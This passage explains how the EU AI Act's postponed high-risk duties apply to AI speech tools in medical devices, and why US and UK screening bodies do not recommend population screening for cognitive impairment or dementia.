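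The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need such an assessment. The duties cover risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A speech tool can therefore reach European patients before the AI duties apply, but it must still meet the medical device rules.

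Even if a regulator allows a test to be sold, health bodies may not recommend screening with it. In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to judge whether the benefits of screening for cognitive impairment outweigh the harms in older adults without symptoms. The UK National Screening Committee has advised against a population screening programme for dementia. Both positions apply to screening by any method. A more accurate speech test would help, but these bodies also need evidence that people who are screened end up better off than people who are not.
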